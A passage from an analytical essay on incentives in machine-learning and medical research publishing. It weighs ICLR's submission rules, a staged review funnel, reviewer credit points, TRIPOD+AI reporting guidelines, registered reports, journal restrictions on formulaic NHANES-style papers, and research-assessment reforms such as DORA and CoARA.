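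ICLR's own figures allow a rough check. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no qualified author, and about 40% of those had an author with more than one such paper. The rule could therefore have affected

0.20 × 0.40 = 8%

of submissions. If each of these authors had exactly two such papers, the rule would have blocked half of the 8%, or 4% of the total, close to the simulated 3.6%. ICLR expected more papers without a qualified author in 2027, so the saving could be larger this time.

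The simulation probably underestimates how much the rule improves the quality of selected papers. It gives newcomers the same range of ability as everyone else, but ICLR reviewers accepted papers with no qualified author half as often as papers by committee members, so the blocked papers may be weaker on average. Some of that difference may instead come from newcomers' unfamiliarity with how to present a paper.

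Arbuzov and colleagues propose changing how conferences judge papers. In their "staged funnel", an AI system first turns back papers that are badly written or contain basic errors. Other authors then rank short summaries of the remaining papers in sets of ten, and each summary goes to 20 people. Only the top 30% of the original submissions get full reviews. In their simulation, this takes 3.4 hours of experts' time per submission instead of 6. It also accepts 95.5% of papers ranked in the top 3–10%, compared with 74% now, so researchers with good papers would have less reason to gamble on extra submissions.

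Nobody has measured how reliably people judge such summaries, and the simulation assumes that ranking one is as informative as a full review. It also counts any taste that all readers share as quality. If readers prefer a new algorithm to a hospital validation, the funnel would apply that preference more consistently, and each reader would spend only a few minutes on an applied paper, leaving little time to overcome it. Authors whose papers were eliminated early would get no written review.

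Zhong would instead reward careful reviewers with points that they could redeem at several conferences. A standard review might earn one point, and an outstanding reviewer might earn three more. Reviewers could exchange five points for an exemption from a review, or 100 for free registration. The model by Liu and colleagues suggests that this could work if the reward is large enough. It is unclear whether free registration would be enough, and someone would have to judge which reviews were careful.

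### Reporting guidelines and registered reports

Health researchers have relied more on rules for reporting studies. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, whether the models use regression or machine learning. Its items include where the patients came from, how the researchers handled missing data and how well the model performed.

Roberts and colleagues set aside most of the relevant COVID-19 imaging papers they found because the papers were poorly documented, a problem that better reporting would solve. But following a checklist doesn't give researchers more patients or skills. A student with only 30 cases of pneumothorax can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly by reporting that number, and readers will then know to distrust her model.

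The original TRIPOD guideline, published in 2015, gives reason to expect only modest improvements from reporting guidelines. Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020) compared prediction studies published in leading medical journals before and after the guideline and found little overall difference in how completely authors reported their work. Most of the models that Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed still had a high risk of bias about three years after TRIPOD came out. Guidelines probably work better when editors return incomplete papers instead of only recommending a checklist.

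Registered reports change what is rewarded by having journals decide, before there are results, whether to publish a study. Researchers submit their question and planned methods. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Running ten variants and reporting only the one that happened to do best therefore doesn't make publication more likely.

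The best-known comparison of registered reports with ordinary papers comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. Only 44% of the registered reports reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports when they are unsure of the answer, which could explain some of the gap, but 52 percentage points is hard to explain without a good deal of selective reporting in ordinary papers.

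In machine learning, a NeurIPS workshop has promoted preregistration, the related practice of recording a plan in public before starting. Karl and colleagues write that it has not caught on, and think this is partly because the field moves fast and researchers need flexibility. Preregistration is also hard to verify. Anyone can download a public benchmark and run a method on it in an afternoon, so a journal can't be sure that authors wrote their plan before seeing the results.

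External validation suits registered reports much better. If the student plans to test a finished model on next year's patients at a second hospital, she can't know the result in advance. A promise of publication would also remove much of the risk such a project now poses to her thesis. She would still need a degree programme that allows time for the patients to arrive, and an employer who values the journal.

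### Restrictions on papers from open datasets

Some journals have become stricter about formulaic papers from open datasets, such as those that link one NHANES variable to one disease. The *Journal of Global Health* has published guidelines for such work. Some Frontiers journals reject papers that only analyse public genetic databases, unless the authors confirm the result in separate patients or in a laboratory. This requirement is close to external validation, and authors can't meet it by rewording a manuscript.

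If the complaint about volume is right, restrictions of this kind should displace more papers than they prevent. An author who needs five publications for a promotion and can no longer place an NHANES paper in one journal will try a different journal or another database. Counting only NHANES papers would then make the policy look more successful than it was. A better check would count one-factor papers across several databases, in journals with and without restrictions. Maupin and colleagues' count of repeated NHANES studies stops in July 2025, too early to show much about rules that journals adopted that year.

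Restrictions can also stop good work. A researcher in a poor country may have access to NHANES but not to any hospital's records, so a requirement for data from a second group of patients would exclude her before anyone had read her analysis.

### Hiring and funding

These reforms leave employers free to count papers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which journal editors and publishers drew up in 2012, addresses employers and funders directly. It asks them not to use a journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite its articles, as a substitute for judging a researcher's work. It also asks them to consider outputs such as datasets and software. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), a mainly European group formed in 2022, go further by committing to rely mainly on expert judgement, with numbers in a supporting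 role, and to keep rankings of institutions out of the assessment of researchers.

DORA fits computing imperfectly, because conferences don't have impact factors in the usual sense. A department could comply with the declaration's wording and still count NeurIPS papers, although that would defeat its purpose. CoARA's commitment on rankings matters more for computing, because CSRankings gives departments a reason to want such papers. But many of the departments that compete hardest in that ranking are American.

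Funders have made some practical changes, such as the narrative CV used by UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder. Applicants describe their contributions instead of just listing publications, so someone who spent two years getting a tool used in a hospital could explain what it did for patients. The explanation helps only if the panel believes the work was difficult, and the format may favour people who write well about themselves or have an AI system write for them.

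In 2015 the Computing Research Association gave computing departments similar advice, recommending that hiring committees judge candidates by their best one or two publications and promotion committees by the best three to five. Over roughly the next decade, the number of top-conference papers per AI faculty member doubled. The advice clearly did not stop people from writing more papers, though it may have slowed the increase, and many departments may never have followed it.

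The idea is still promising because it changes the reward rather than restricting submissions. If a committee reads only three papers, a fourth helps only if it is better than one of those three. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the reward for measured work falls sharply, and the student could spend eight months on a hospital validation with little harm to her career. Some pressure to write more papers would remain, since a person who writes twelve has more chances of producing three outstanding ones than a person who writes four. A committee could reduce this pressure further by counting a thorough validation as one of the three.

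Universities can't change what is rewarded across the whole field. Acceptance at ICLR also raises a researcher's chance of a job at a large technology firm, and neither DORA nor CoARA was designed for those firms. Doctoral students unsure whether they will work at a university or a company have to prepare for both, so they may keep collecting conference papers even if every university they apply to has stopped counting them.
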